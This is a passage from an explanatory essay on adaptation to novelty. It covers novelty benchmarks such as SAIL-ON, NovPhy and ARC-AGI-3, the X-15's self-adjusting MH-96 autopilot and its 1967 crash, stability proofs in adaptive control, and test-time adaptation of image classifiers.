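After hard class changes, the agent won 29% of its games, little more than the 25% that four equal players would each win. This was the only condition in which a rival team did better, although the rival correctly detected the change in only 24% of trials, compared with the agent's 48%. If all trials count equally, the agent won at most about 60% (29/48) of games in the trials where it correctly detected the change, even if all its wins came from those trials. That is well below its usual 76%, so detecting the change was not enough. A likely reason is that the agent adapts by replacing values in a fixed formula, which may have no value to replace for a new kind of property or action. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the evaluators kept the changes secret. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that such secrecy makes results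 hard for reviewers to verify, but consider it essential.

The hard representation changes produced the opposite pattern. The agent won 82% of its games but correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials. Those trials cannot account for its success, because even if it won every game in them, it also won (82 − 32)/68, or about 73.5%, of the remaining games.

An agent can win under changed rules without noticing the change, for several reasons. The change may have had little effect on good play. The agent may have read the new layout from the game state and calculated with it correctly, whether or not it reported anything unusual. Or the change may have hurt its opponents more. Something like this probably happened with the medium attribute changes, after which the agent won 94% of its games, far more than under the normal rules. These explanations have different implications for how the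 agent would handle the next unexpected change, and the win rate alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

Holder and colleagues conclude from the programme that performance after a change does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. They report that some agents withstood a change without adapting, because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed. This robustness is valuable, but it protects an agent only from changes to details it doesn't use. It can also hide a missed opportunity. If a door that used to need a key is now unlocked, an agent that still fetches the key will succeed as often as before and never find the shorter route.

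### Angry Birds with the gravity reversed

A better test would make the old solution fail and compare an agent with a frozen copy of itself. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) did both with a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They designed each task so that the old shot would fail and any solution had to account for the change.

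Gamage and colleagues ran the same learning program in three versions. One had frozen weights, one kept updating its network after the change, and one had an extra component for handling novelty. They told the programs when the change came, so the results measure only how well the programs adapted. When a fan began to blow objects off course, the frozen version passed 6% of the later tasks, the updating version 21% and the version with the extra component 73%. When gravity reversed, the figures were 0%, 0% and 1%. The researchers explain that the third version relied on a supplied tool for calculating trajectories, which assumed normal gravity. The program could not correct this assumption by learning.

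Human volunteers passed 92% of their last tasks under reversed gravity after at most four attempts, while the programs had 40. Much stronger systems exist in 2026, but the result shows that a system can keep updating without adapting when the fault lies in a part that the updates do not change.

### The drop, the recovery and the level finally reached

Researchers who test how agents respond to novelty usually measure how far performance drops at first, how long it takes to recover, and what level it finally reaches. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

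In an example from *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to move through a small grid, pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal. They trained it for 500,000 steps by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Then they changed which of two keys opened the door. The agent's reward fell to 0.0531 and rose to 0.22 after one more episode of learning. It took about 300,000 more steps to level off at about 0.8, which is slow for such a simple rule change.

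Balloch and colleagues call the figure of 0.0531 the agent's "resilience", which they define as performance after the change but before any adaptation, minus the performance of an agent that acts at random (zero here). Most authors would call this robustness. Under NovGrid's definition, an agent permanently stuck at half its former performance would be more resilient than one that dropped to the random level, and so scored zero, but recovered completely within ten episodes. The paper's other measures, the number of steps to recover and the final level, are closer to what engineers mean by rebound.

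SAIL-ON compared each agent with a baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty. One measure divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Suppose the baseline won half its games before the change, and the agent drops from 80% to 60%. The ratio is 60/50 = 1.2, which looks like a gain although the agent has lost a quarter of its performance. Another measure is

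P_agent / (P_agent + P_baseline)

with both performances taken after the change. Evaluators calculated it for the first tenth of the games after the change, for the last tenth and for all of them, so that it showed the immediate effect, the final level and the overall result. But if the agent wins 10% of its games and the baseline 5%, the value is 0.67, and nothing in that number reveals that both have collapsed. Ratios like these are safe to interpret only next to the raw win rates.

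None of these measures includes the effort that recovery takes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, published in August 2026, measures that effort for simulated robots doing 400 household tasks. Its "recovery cost" is the total extra planning, movement and risk between a task going off course and getting back on course, relative to the work that remained. Two of the ten methods tested, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high.

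The paper also measures how much stress an agent can take before its work becomes unacceptable, a version of Woods's graceful extensibility. No method was best on every measure. Changes intended to make one agent degrade more gracefully raised its completion score under stress from 0.83 to 0.92, but its recovery cost rose from 37 to 100. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of resilience a task needs, and a single score would hide this trade-off.

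### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

SAIL-ON's agents knew the normal game before the rules changed, but players of ARC-AGI-3 are told neither the rules nor the goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on two-dimensional grids, announced on 25 March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of AI tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. Players have to try actions, watch what happens, work out what counts as success and plan how to achieve it. Each game has several levels, and later ones add new objects or constraints to what the player has already learned.

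The score depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to *VISTA* (2026), completing a level with the baseline number of actions earns 100%, fewer actions earn up to 115%, more actions earn partial credit, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, if three levels had weights of 1, 2 and 3, a player who earned 115% on the first two and failed the third would have 3 × 115/6 = 57.5%, which the cap would reduce to 50%.

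People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves.

Frontier models scored under 1% at the launch, and so did two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Some of the difficulty may have come from the grids. When *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five games as short strings of text, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions matched the originals only roughly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

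Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" setup uses the model developer's tools for preserving reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
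| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure for Claude Fable 5.2, 79%, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Small teams have also caught up. Tufa Labs, which won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, reached 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

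ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI might solve the games but need far more exploration than a person.

This is strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. It is weaker evidence about the problem SAIL-ON posed, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 can tell from the start that everything is new. In Monopoly, the change came without warning in the middle of a game the agent already knew, so an agent that relied on its old knowledge would make mistakes. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

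### How a model learns a game with its weights fixed

The language models in these tests did not change their weights as they played. Let θ stand for the weights and hₜ for everything in the model's context at turn t: the earlier screens, the actions it took and the notes it made. Its next action is

aₜ = f(hₜ; θ)

with some randomness. θ stays the same throughout, but h grows with every move. If the model presses a button and a wall moves, the result becomes part of the input for the next decision. The model can write down a possible rule, choose an action that would test it, and keep or discard the rule when it sees the outcome. So the same screen can lead to a different action on turn 50 than on turn 5. This is in-context adaptation, with h as the extra signal s.

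In its notes, GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for objects, positions and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test, ARC Prize also let it run code, and it wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. It also added one that checked its predictions against what happened, which is a small-scale version of the monitoring that a resilient system needs.

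An OpenAI experiment gives the clearest evidence that this kind of learning depends on what stays in the context. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the comparison used one model with the same weights, so the difference must come from the setup. The comparison does not show how much each of the two settings contributed.

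ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, and the foundation later acknowledged this by publishing two scores. The standard score indicates how well a model selects what to write down. The adapted score is closer to how the system would perform in a product, so it is more relevant to whether a deployed system will adapt, as long as the product uses the same settings.

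Scores on the standard setup have also risen since March, from under 1% to 81.2%, so memory settings do not explain the whole rise. But they make a large difference even for the best models. Depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup. This may be because a model that keeps its conclusions has less to work out again at each move. However, the adapter makes oversight harder because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the model carries forward.

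### What disappears with the context

The model loses h when the session ends, so it has to discover the rules of the same game again unless someone has saved the notes. A person who had solved the game would normally remember some of it the next day.

An agent can also lose knowledge partway through a game. Its context window is finite, and a summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. If the rules change later, the summary may have left out an observation the agent now needs. Faisal reports that one entry that won a prize in the ARC competition's paper track avoids this by keeping a complete history of what the model saw and did and letting the model search it with code.

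In-context adaptation also depends on what the model learned in earlier training. A model can combine familiar ideas such as walls, keys and moving enemies into a new set of rules within a few dozen moves. NovGrid's agent, which had learned only its one small world, needed hundreds of thousands of steps to switch keys. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests why developers prefer to supply new information through the context when they can. If the model's weights do not support the right response to that information, a longer record of the game will not help.

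Forgetting also has advantages. A model with fixed weights cannot lose its earlier abilities by learning a new game, and closing the session erases any false conclusions it reached. Mistakes are harder to undo in controllers that adjust their own settings in flight, because a bad adjustment can crash the aircraft before anyone can reset the controller.

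## The X-15 rocket plane and its self-adjusting autopilot

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its engine took it as high as 354,200 feet or, on other flights, to more than six times the speed of sound. Two of the three aircraft had conventional stability systems. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell autopilot that adjusted its own settings in flight. NASA used it on 65 flights, and on the last the aircraft broke up and the pilot died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Engineers disagree about how far the self-adjustment was to blame.

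### From thick air to near vacuum

Gyroscopes in the X-15 measured how fast the aircraft was rotating. The autopilot compared this rate with the one the pilot had asked for and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain was how strongly it reacted, measured in degrees of surface movement for each degree per second of error.

The same tail movement has very different effects in thick and thin air. The force on the tail depends on dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. On these flights, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

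A simplified equation shows why this matters. Let e be the error in the turning rate, L the effectiveness of the tail, K the gain and T the delay before the tail responds. Then

de(t)/dt = −L · K · e(t − T)

The error dies away only if L · K · T is less than π/2. Above that limit, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing, and the aircraft's oscillations grow. The highest safe gain, called the critical gain, is therefore π/(2LT).

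Suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds and L rises from 1 in thin air to 100 in thick air. The critical gain falls from 15.7 to 0.157. A fixed gain of 0.15 is just safe in thick air, but in thin air a wobble takes more than six seconds to shrink to about a third of its size. A gain of 1.5 would cut that time to about half a second, but it is almost ten times too high for thick air.

Speed is another difficulty. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) calculate in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* that an aircraft's natural damping falls by a factor of about 20 between 200 and 4,000 knots, even at the same dynamic pressure.

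Engineers can deal with this by scheduling the gain, which means measuring the flight conditions and looking up a suitable value in a table. This is still a fixed rule, and it requires reliable air measurements and good prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The designers of the MH-96 wanted an autopilot that needed neither.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

In the simplified equation, the oscillation at the critical gain has a period of 4T, whatever the value of L. A controller can therefore monitor one known frequency for oscillation without any data on the air outside. The MH-96 used this principle. Its designers set the warning frequency above that of the aircraft's own motions and below that of its structural vibrations.

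The process had several steps. A simple circuit turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired turning rate, which built up with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The autopilot multiplied the difference between desired and actual rates by the gain and sent the result to the tail. Meanwhile, a component called the gain changer filtered the signal to the tail so that only oscillations near the warning frequency remained, and measured their amplitude A. It compared A with a preset level A₀ and adjusted the gain roughly according to

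dK/dt = c · (A₀ − A), with c > 0

The autopilot raised the gain when there was little or no oscillation and lowered it when the oscillation grew past the preset level. The aircraft therefore flew with a slight tremor at the edge of instability, where the gain was highest and the response closest to what the pilot had asked for. Lorenzo and colleagues describe this as operating with essentially no gain margin, the safety factor engineers normally leave between the gain in use and the critical gain.

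The X-15's MH-96 autopilot adjusted to changing air conditions using only the strength of a small tremor in its control signals. When the tremor grew too strong, the autopilot lowered its gain, which set how strongly it responded to the aircraft's motion. When the tremor faded, it raised the gain. Any other signal near the tremor's frequency could therefore lower the gain by mistake, and anything that hid the tremor could raise it.

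### Sixty-five flights

NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 helped most when the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere. Its high gain in thin air damped out most of the swinging before aerodynamic forces built up. Pilots of the other two aircraft often had to ride out oscillations, which they could easily make worse by correcting at the wrong moment. In the review, an X-15 pilot calls the third aircraft, which had the MH-96, "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

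The system also tolerated changes to the aircraft. Technicians coated one tail surface with experimental heat-resistant material, which made it an inch thicker than the other, and the handling stayed the same. In a simulator, engineers altered the aerodynamics until nobody could have flown the aircraft unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable control. These results are the best evidence for the system, because a table of gains prepared for the original aircraft would not have accounted for such changes.

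In most phases of flight, pilots rated the fixed-gain X-15 about as highly as the one with the adaptive MH-96 autopilot. The fixed-gain aircraft's damping varied but stayed strong enough that they noticed no wobble, so the MH-96's steadier damping gained them little. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, point out that the conventional system had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6. They advise designers to consider a few preset gain levels before accepting the complexity of an adaptive system.

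The gain changer also rarely held the gain at the critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise and frequent stick movements contain some oscillation near the warning frequency, so they drove the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so no tremor appeared and the gain drifted upwards until a larger disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. Pilots seldom noticed either error. But on two flights the gain in pitch was far above critical, the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch commands took up all their movement, none was left for roll.

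The MH-96 had two channels for each direction of control, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. NASA's Flight Research Center counted ten electronic failures, of which the pilots noticed one. This compensation made the system more reliable, but a pilot could not feel how much reserve was left, so Woods's advice to watch for saturation would have been hard to follow in the X-15.

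### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams planned to fly to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a probe in the right wingtip began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted nearly three minutes. NASA had not required environmental tests of such equipment because it did not consider the equipment critical to the flight. Warning lights came on and Adams reported them, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good.

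Thompson and Welsh explain that the noise repeatedly made the gain changer lower the gain, although the air conditions did not require it. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 switched these on automatically when its average gain rose above 90% of the maximum and off when it fell below 60%. The noise therefore left Adams without automatic rocket control for most of the time above the atmosphere, and no light or dial showed that it was off.

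The pilot eventually switched to a manual control for the rockets. He apparently misread his attitude indicator, which was in a mode that pilots seldom used, and turned the aircraft further off course until it was flying sideways. At about 240,000 feet it went into a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived upside down into thickening air. By then the gain was at its maximum, because large commands and fast rotation had hidden the signals that would normally have lowered it. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll effectively, and after 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

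The MH-96's gain was too low when Adams needed the rockets and too high when the air thickened. The system kept updating throughout, but it did not adapt to these changes in conditions.

### Gain, filters or both

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how the interaction between the controller and the aircraft might have led to the crash. Its account is based on a simulation that *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System and Application* (Dydek, 2007) describes in detail. Dydek modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and dived, and an oscillation in the controller prevented the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

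The simulation matches the real flight less closely than it seems to. Dydek said no flight-recorder data were available and took the order of events from a radio transcript. Yet Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the altitude, attitude, tail commands and pitch gain, and they describe noise in the gain changer but no damaged or weakened tail surface. The real aircraft recovered from its spin, but the simulated one never did. Dydek also thought the model probably stopped being accurate soon after the dive began, some 250 to 300 seconds into the flight, and the oscillation Dydek singles out occurs at 250 to 275 seconds.

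In 2017, Orr and Dennehy concluded instead that the adaptation was not a cause of the accident. They blamed a design error in the controller's fixed filters, which appeared when the actuators (the devices that move the tail) reached their speed limit. Both had worked on NASA's 2014 reassessment, which used reconstructed flight data and simulation of the MH-96, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). The reassessment therefore had a firmer basis than a radio transcript.

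NASA's own history makes their explanation plausible. Shortly before the first flight, engineers found that the autopilot could make the tail surfaces resonate, so they added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies but delays the signals it lets through. NASA Flight Research Center reports that this delay caused sustained oscillations, and that the engineers had to weaken the filter and lower the whole range of gains to reduce them to an acceptable level. An actuator at its speed limit adds more delay. In the simplified equation, doubling T halves the critical gain, so an unchanged gain that was safe can become unsafe.

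Dydek's simulation could not have tested this explanation. It left out the notch filter because the model had no structural vibrations to suppress, and its actuators, as described, had limits on how far they could turn the control surfaces but not on how fast.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an increase in any one factor can push L · K · T past its limit. As the aircraft fell, L rose with the thickening air, the filters and slow actuators increased T, and the gain changer failed to reduce K. The best test would be to simulate the dive with the real filters and actuators while holding the gain at the modest level used in the other two aircraft. If the oscillation still appeared, the adaptive gain was not necessary to cause it.

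Even then, the adaptation would still have played a part in the accident, because the gain changer's response to noise had already switched off the rockets. Barshi and colleagues, whose co-author Orr also worked on the 2017 analysis, list the design of the adaptive gain among the contributing factors, along with the display, missing backup instruments and pilot errors. They believe the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it. Thompson and Welsh wrote that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final instability, but they fairly concluded that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises.

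Some engineers who blame the MH-96 still favour adaptive control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky replaced the MH-96 in the simulation with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the weakened tail surface. They concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. They designed the new controller to handle a loss of tail effectiveness and then tested it on that failure, and the simulation had no pilot who could misread an instrument. They also built it on top of a good conventional controller and did not report how that controller would have performed alone in the same scenario.

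### Rohrs's counterexample

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability, and theorists set out to provide one for later designs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the effort from a rule devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958. The rule moved each setting in the direction that reduced the error, much as neural networks are trained now, but it could become unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. From the mid-1960s, researchers instead derived update rules from an energy-like quantity that they could prove would never increase.

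A small example shows how such a proof works. Let y be an unwanted deviation that the controller should bring to zero, u its command and γ a positive number that sets the speed of learning:

dy/dt = −y + 2u, u = −Ky, dK/dt = γy²

The gain K rises whenever the deviation y is not zero. The function V = y²/2 + K²/γ changes at the rate (−y² − 2Ky²) + 2Ky² = −y², so it never increases. Therefore, y and K stay bounded and y decays to zero, whatever value of γ the designer chooses.

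In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed that controllers with proofs of this type could still go unstable. Real equipment contains small, fast effects that designers leave out of their equations. In Rohrs's best-known example, the system above has one more component, with the transfer function

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

For slow signals this is almost exactly 1, so an engineer could easily overlook it. But it delays fast signals. With a constant gain K, the behaviour of the whole loop now depends on the roots of

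s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K

and a standard test for such polynomials gives stability only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, or K below about 17. Without the extra component, any positive gain was safe.

Now add a little noise or vibration, so that the measured deviation never quite reaches zero. The update depends on its square, which is never negative, so K can rise but cannot fall. If the measured deviation has an average square of 0.01 and γ is 1, K climbs by 0.01 per second and passes 17 after about 28 minutes. Until then the controller appears to work well. Afterwards the oscillation grows, which increases y² and makes K rise faster still. (Rohrs and colleagues used more elaborate update rules, but a slow drift of this sort was among the failures they found.)

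The proof was valid, but the equations it assumed left out part of the real system. The older MH-96 was in one respect safer than this controller, because it lowered its gain when it detected the warning oscillation.

### Bounds, pauses and informative inputs

Researchers in the 1980s developed several remedies that form the basis of robust adaptive control. The simplest is to bound the settings. In the example, capping K at 10 stops noise from pushing it past 17. The modern controller in Dydek's simulation uses a softer bound, an extra term in the update that is zero until the settings exceed a chosen size and then pulls them back. Setting a bound requires some advance knowledge of what is safe, and the bound prevents adaptation to any change that needs a value beyond it. It also has to suit current conditions. The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but a maximum chosen for thin air was far too high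 in thick air.

Designers can also add a dead zone, which pauses adaptation when errors are small. If the noise never exceeds 0.2, the controller updates K only when the measured deviation is larger than that, and the slow drift stops. However, the designer must know roughly how large the noise can get, and the controller no longer adapts to real errors below the threshold. A dead zone would probably not have saved the X-15, because the electrical disturbance was severe enough at one point to disconnect the pitch and roll actuators.

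The remaining remedy is to give the controller informative inputs. Suppose it is learning two numbers, a and b, in the formula ar + b, and the command r stays at 2. If the right output is 10, then a = 3 and b = 4 fit, but so do a = 4 and b = 2. Noise can move the controller from one pair to the other without visible error. If r then changes to 5, the first pair gives 19 and the second gives 22. A command that keeps varying enough to distinguish such cases is called persistently exciting, and Annaswamy and Fradkov report that such a command can make the original update rules robust without modification.

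The drawback is that somebody has to disturb the system to learn about it, a problem the phone network also had when it experimented after a disaster. A pilot coming out of a spin has little room for such probing. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict between probing and caution as dual control.

These remedies made adaptive controllers safer, but certifying them is still difficult. NASA later developed a neural-network controller for an F-15 test aircraft, which replaces a few adjustable gains with a network of weights. Aircraft engineers normally certify a controller by its margins, such as how far the gain could rise before the aircraft went unstable, but the standard calculations assume a linear system with fixed settings. Dydek proposed finding equivalent margins by simulation, increasing one disturbance at a time until the aircraft failed to complete a manoeuvre.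 At 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, the modern adaptive controller withstood a much greater loss of tail effectiveness than the conventional controller it was built on. But Dydek warned against high adaptation rates, because they reduced the time delay that the aircraft could tolerate.

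## Image classifiers that adjust themselves to corrupted pictures

An image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "dog" or "truck", can become less accurate when fog or a dirty lens degrades the pictures. Test-time adaptation is the attempt to adjust a trained classifier using the unlabelled pictures that arrive. The X-15's autopilot could use gyroscopes to measure how far the aircraft's motion was from what the pilot wanted, but a classifier in use has no comparable measure of which answers are wrong.

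The research mostly concerns covariate shift, since fog doesn't change the correct label for a picture of a dog. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), covers only this kind of shift. Its example of concept shift, where the same appearance comes to need a different label, is a road surface whose appearance means "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet. A classifier that keeps confidently answering "safe" can't detect that kind of change from unlabelled pictures.

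### Tent and the entropy of a guess

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which much of the later work builds. A classifier gives each category c a probability p_c, and the entropy

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

measures how evenly it spreads its probability. With two categories at 70% and 30%, H is about 0.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). At 95% and 5% it is about 0.20. The fall from 0.61 to 0.20 is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, because the right answer appears nowhere in the formula.

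Tent adjusts the classifier to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions on the incoming pictures. This approach is based on two correlations found on corrupted test pictures. Confident predictions were more often correct, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

The adjustment touches less than 1% of the weights. Networks of this type contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal measurement x according to

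x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x, and training has set the scale γ and the shift β. An ordinary classifier keeps the μ and σ of its training pictures. Tent recomputes them from each incoming batch, typically 64 pictures. If fog halves every value of x, it also halves μ and σ, and the normalised value comes out as before. Tent then moves γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, which affects the next batch.

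### The gains of 2020

The standard tests take well-known picture collections and add 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C has 1,000 categories, CIFAR-10-C has 10 and CIFAR-100-C has 100. Wang and colleagues reported these error rates, for the CIFAR sets at the highest severity and for ImageNet-C averaged over all five:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
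|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40.8% | 67.2% | – |
| Only μ and σ recomputed | 17.3% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% | 44.0% |

On ImageNet-C, Tent also had a lower error rate than two methods that train a classifier in advance to resist corruption, whose best error rates were 50.2% and 51.7%.

Most of the improvement on the CIFAR sets came from recomputing μ and σ, which accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C. A bad estimate of μ or σ lasts for only one batch because both are recomputed for the next, but changes to γ and β accumulate, so a bad update can affect later batches.

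Tent can make a classifier less accurate. In the original paper, a classifier trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of photographed house numbers wrong without Tent and 79.8% wrong with it.

### How confidence feeds on itself

A reduced example with two categories, A and B, shows how lowering entropy can go wrong. Let p be the probability of A and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the classifier's score, which is positive when it favours A. Then

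dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

so a step that lowers H pushes z further from zero, in whichever direction it already leans. Tent's scales and shifts apply to every picture, so the pictures pull on one another. Take one picture of A with score s, one of B with score −s, and a single shared shift b that the method may adjust. At b = 0 the two pulls cancel.

Noise can move b slightly towards A. If the classifier was more than about 82% confident in each answer, the B picture then pulls harder and b returns to zero. Below 82%, the A picture pulls harder, and the shift grows until the classifier assigns both pictures to A. After that, both pictures push b further towards A. Corruption tends to lower confidence, so it moves a classifier towards this unstable range when adjustment is most needed.

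Minimizing entropy on a single picture has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the leading category. Wang and colleagues knew this and tried to prevent it by adjusting shared weights on whole batches. But a classifier that labels every picture "dog" with complete certainty also has zero entropy, and many methods drift towards that state over long streams of pictures.

### 7.5 million pictures and a periodic reset

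Early tests hid the problem because they restored the original weights before each type of corruption. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, removed that help. They generated streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one corruption gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. They say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen model. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used network:

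| Method | Easy stream | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Only μ and σ recomputed | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and EATA both have safeguards against collapse. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at each step, and EATA adds a penalty when weights move away from their original values. ETA is EATA without the penalty. RDumb uses ETA's learning rule but restores all the original weights after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 pictures. On the medium stream, this reset alone raises accuracy from 1.1% with ETA to 38.9% with RDumb.

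Resetting loses little accuracy because the useful learning happens quickly. ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 12,500 pictures and then slowly declined. The interval between resets also made little difference in a preliminary test, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

RDumb doesn't need to detect that something has gone wrong, which suits a system that can't observe its own errors, but its accuracy dips after every reset, including unnecessary ones. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the predictions in a batch are concentrated in fewer categories than their running average. They restore the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin, and restore more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. On the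 hard stream, this method reached 22.2% accuracy, against 15.4% for resets at fixed intervals with the same learning method. When the researchers made the length of each corruption random, fixed resets on the hard stream did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%).

Predictions may also be concentrated in a few categories because the stream contains only a few, and the method can't separate this case from a failing classifier. Lim and colleagues found that this matters less than one would expect, because unnecessary resets improved accuracy in their test. This may be because a batch dominated by a few categories is bad to learn from even when the classifier is working properly.

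### A teacher that drifts

Many later methods add a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose answers guide the copy that learns. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the learner's:

θ_teacher ← β · θ_teacher + (1 − β) · θ_learner

Here β is an averaging factor, commonly 0.999, and is unrelated to the shift in the normalisation layers. After n steps, the original weights' direct share in the teacher is βⁿ. With β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of weights averaged in from the learner, including the effects of the learner's mistakes.

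In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) conclude that averaging the teacher only postpones collapse. With one common training objective, a learner with an averaged teacher scored 27.3% on a single pass through ImageNet-C but 7.9% over 20 passes, below the frozen model's 18.0%. With the original network as a permanent teacher, the learner scored 28.8% on a single pass and 31.3% over 20.

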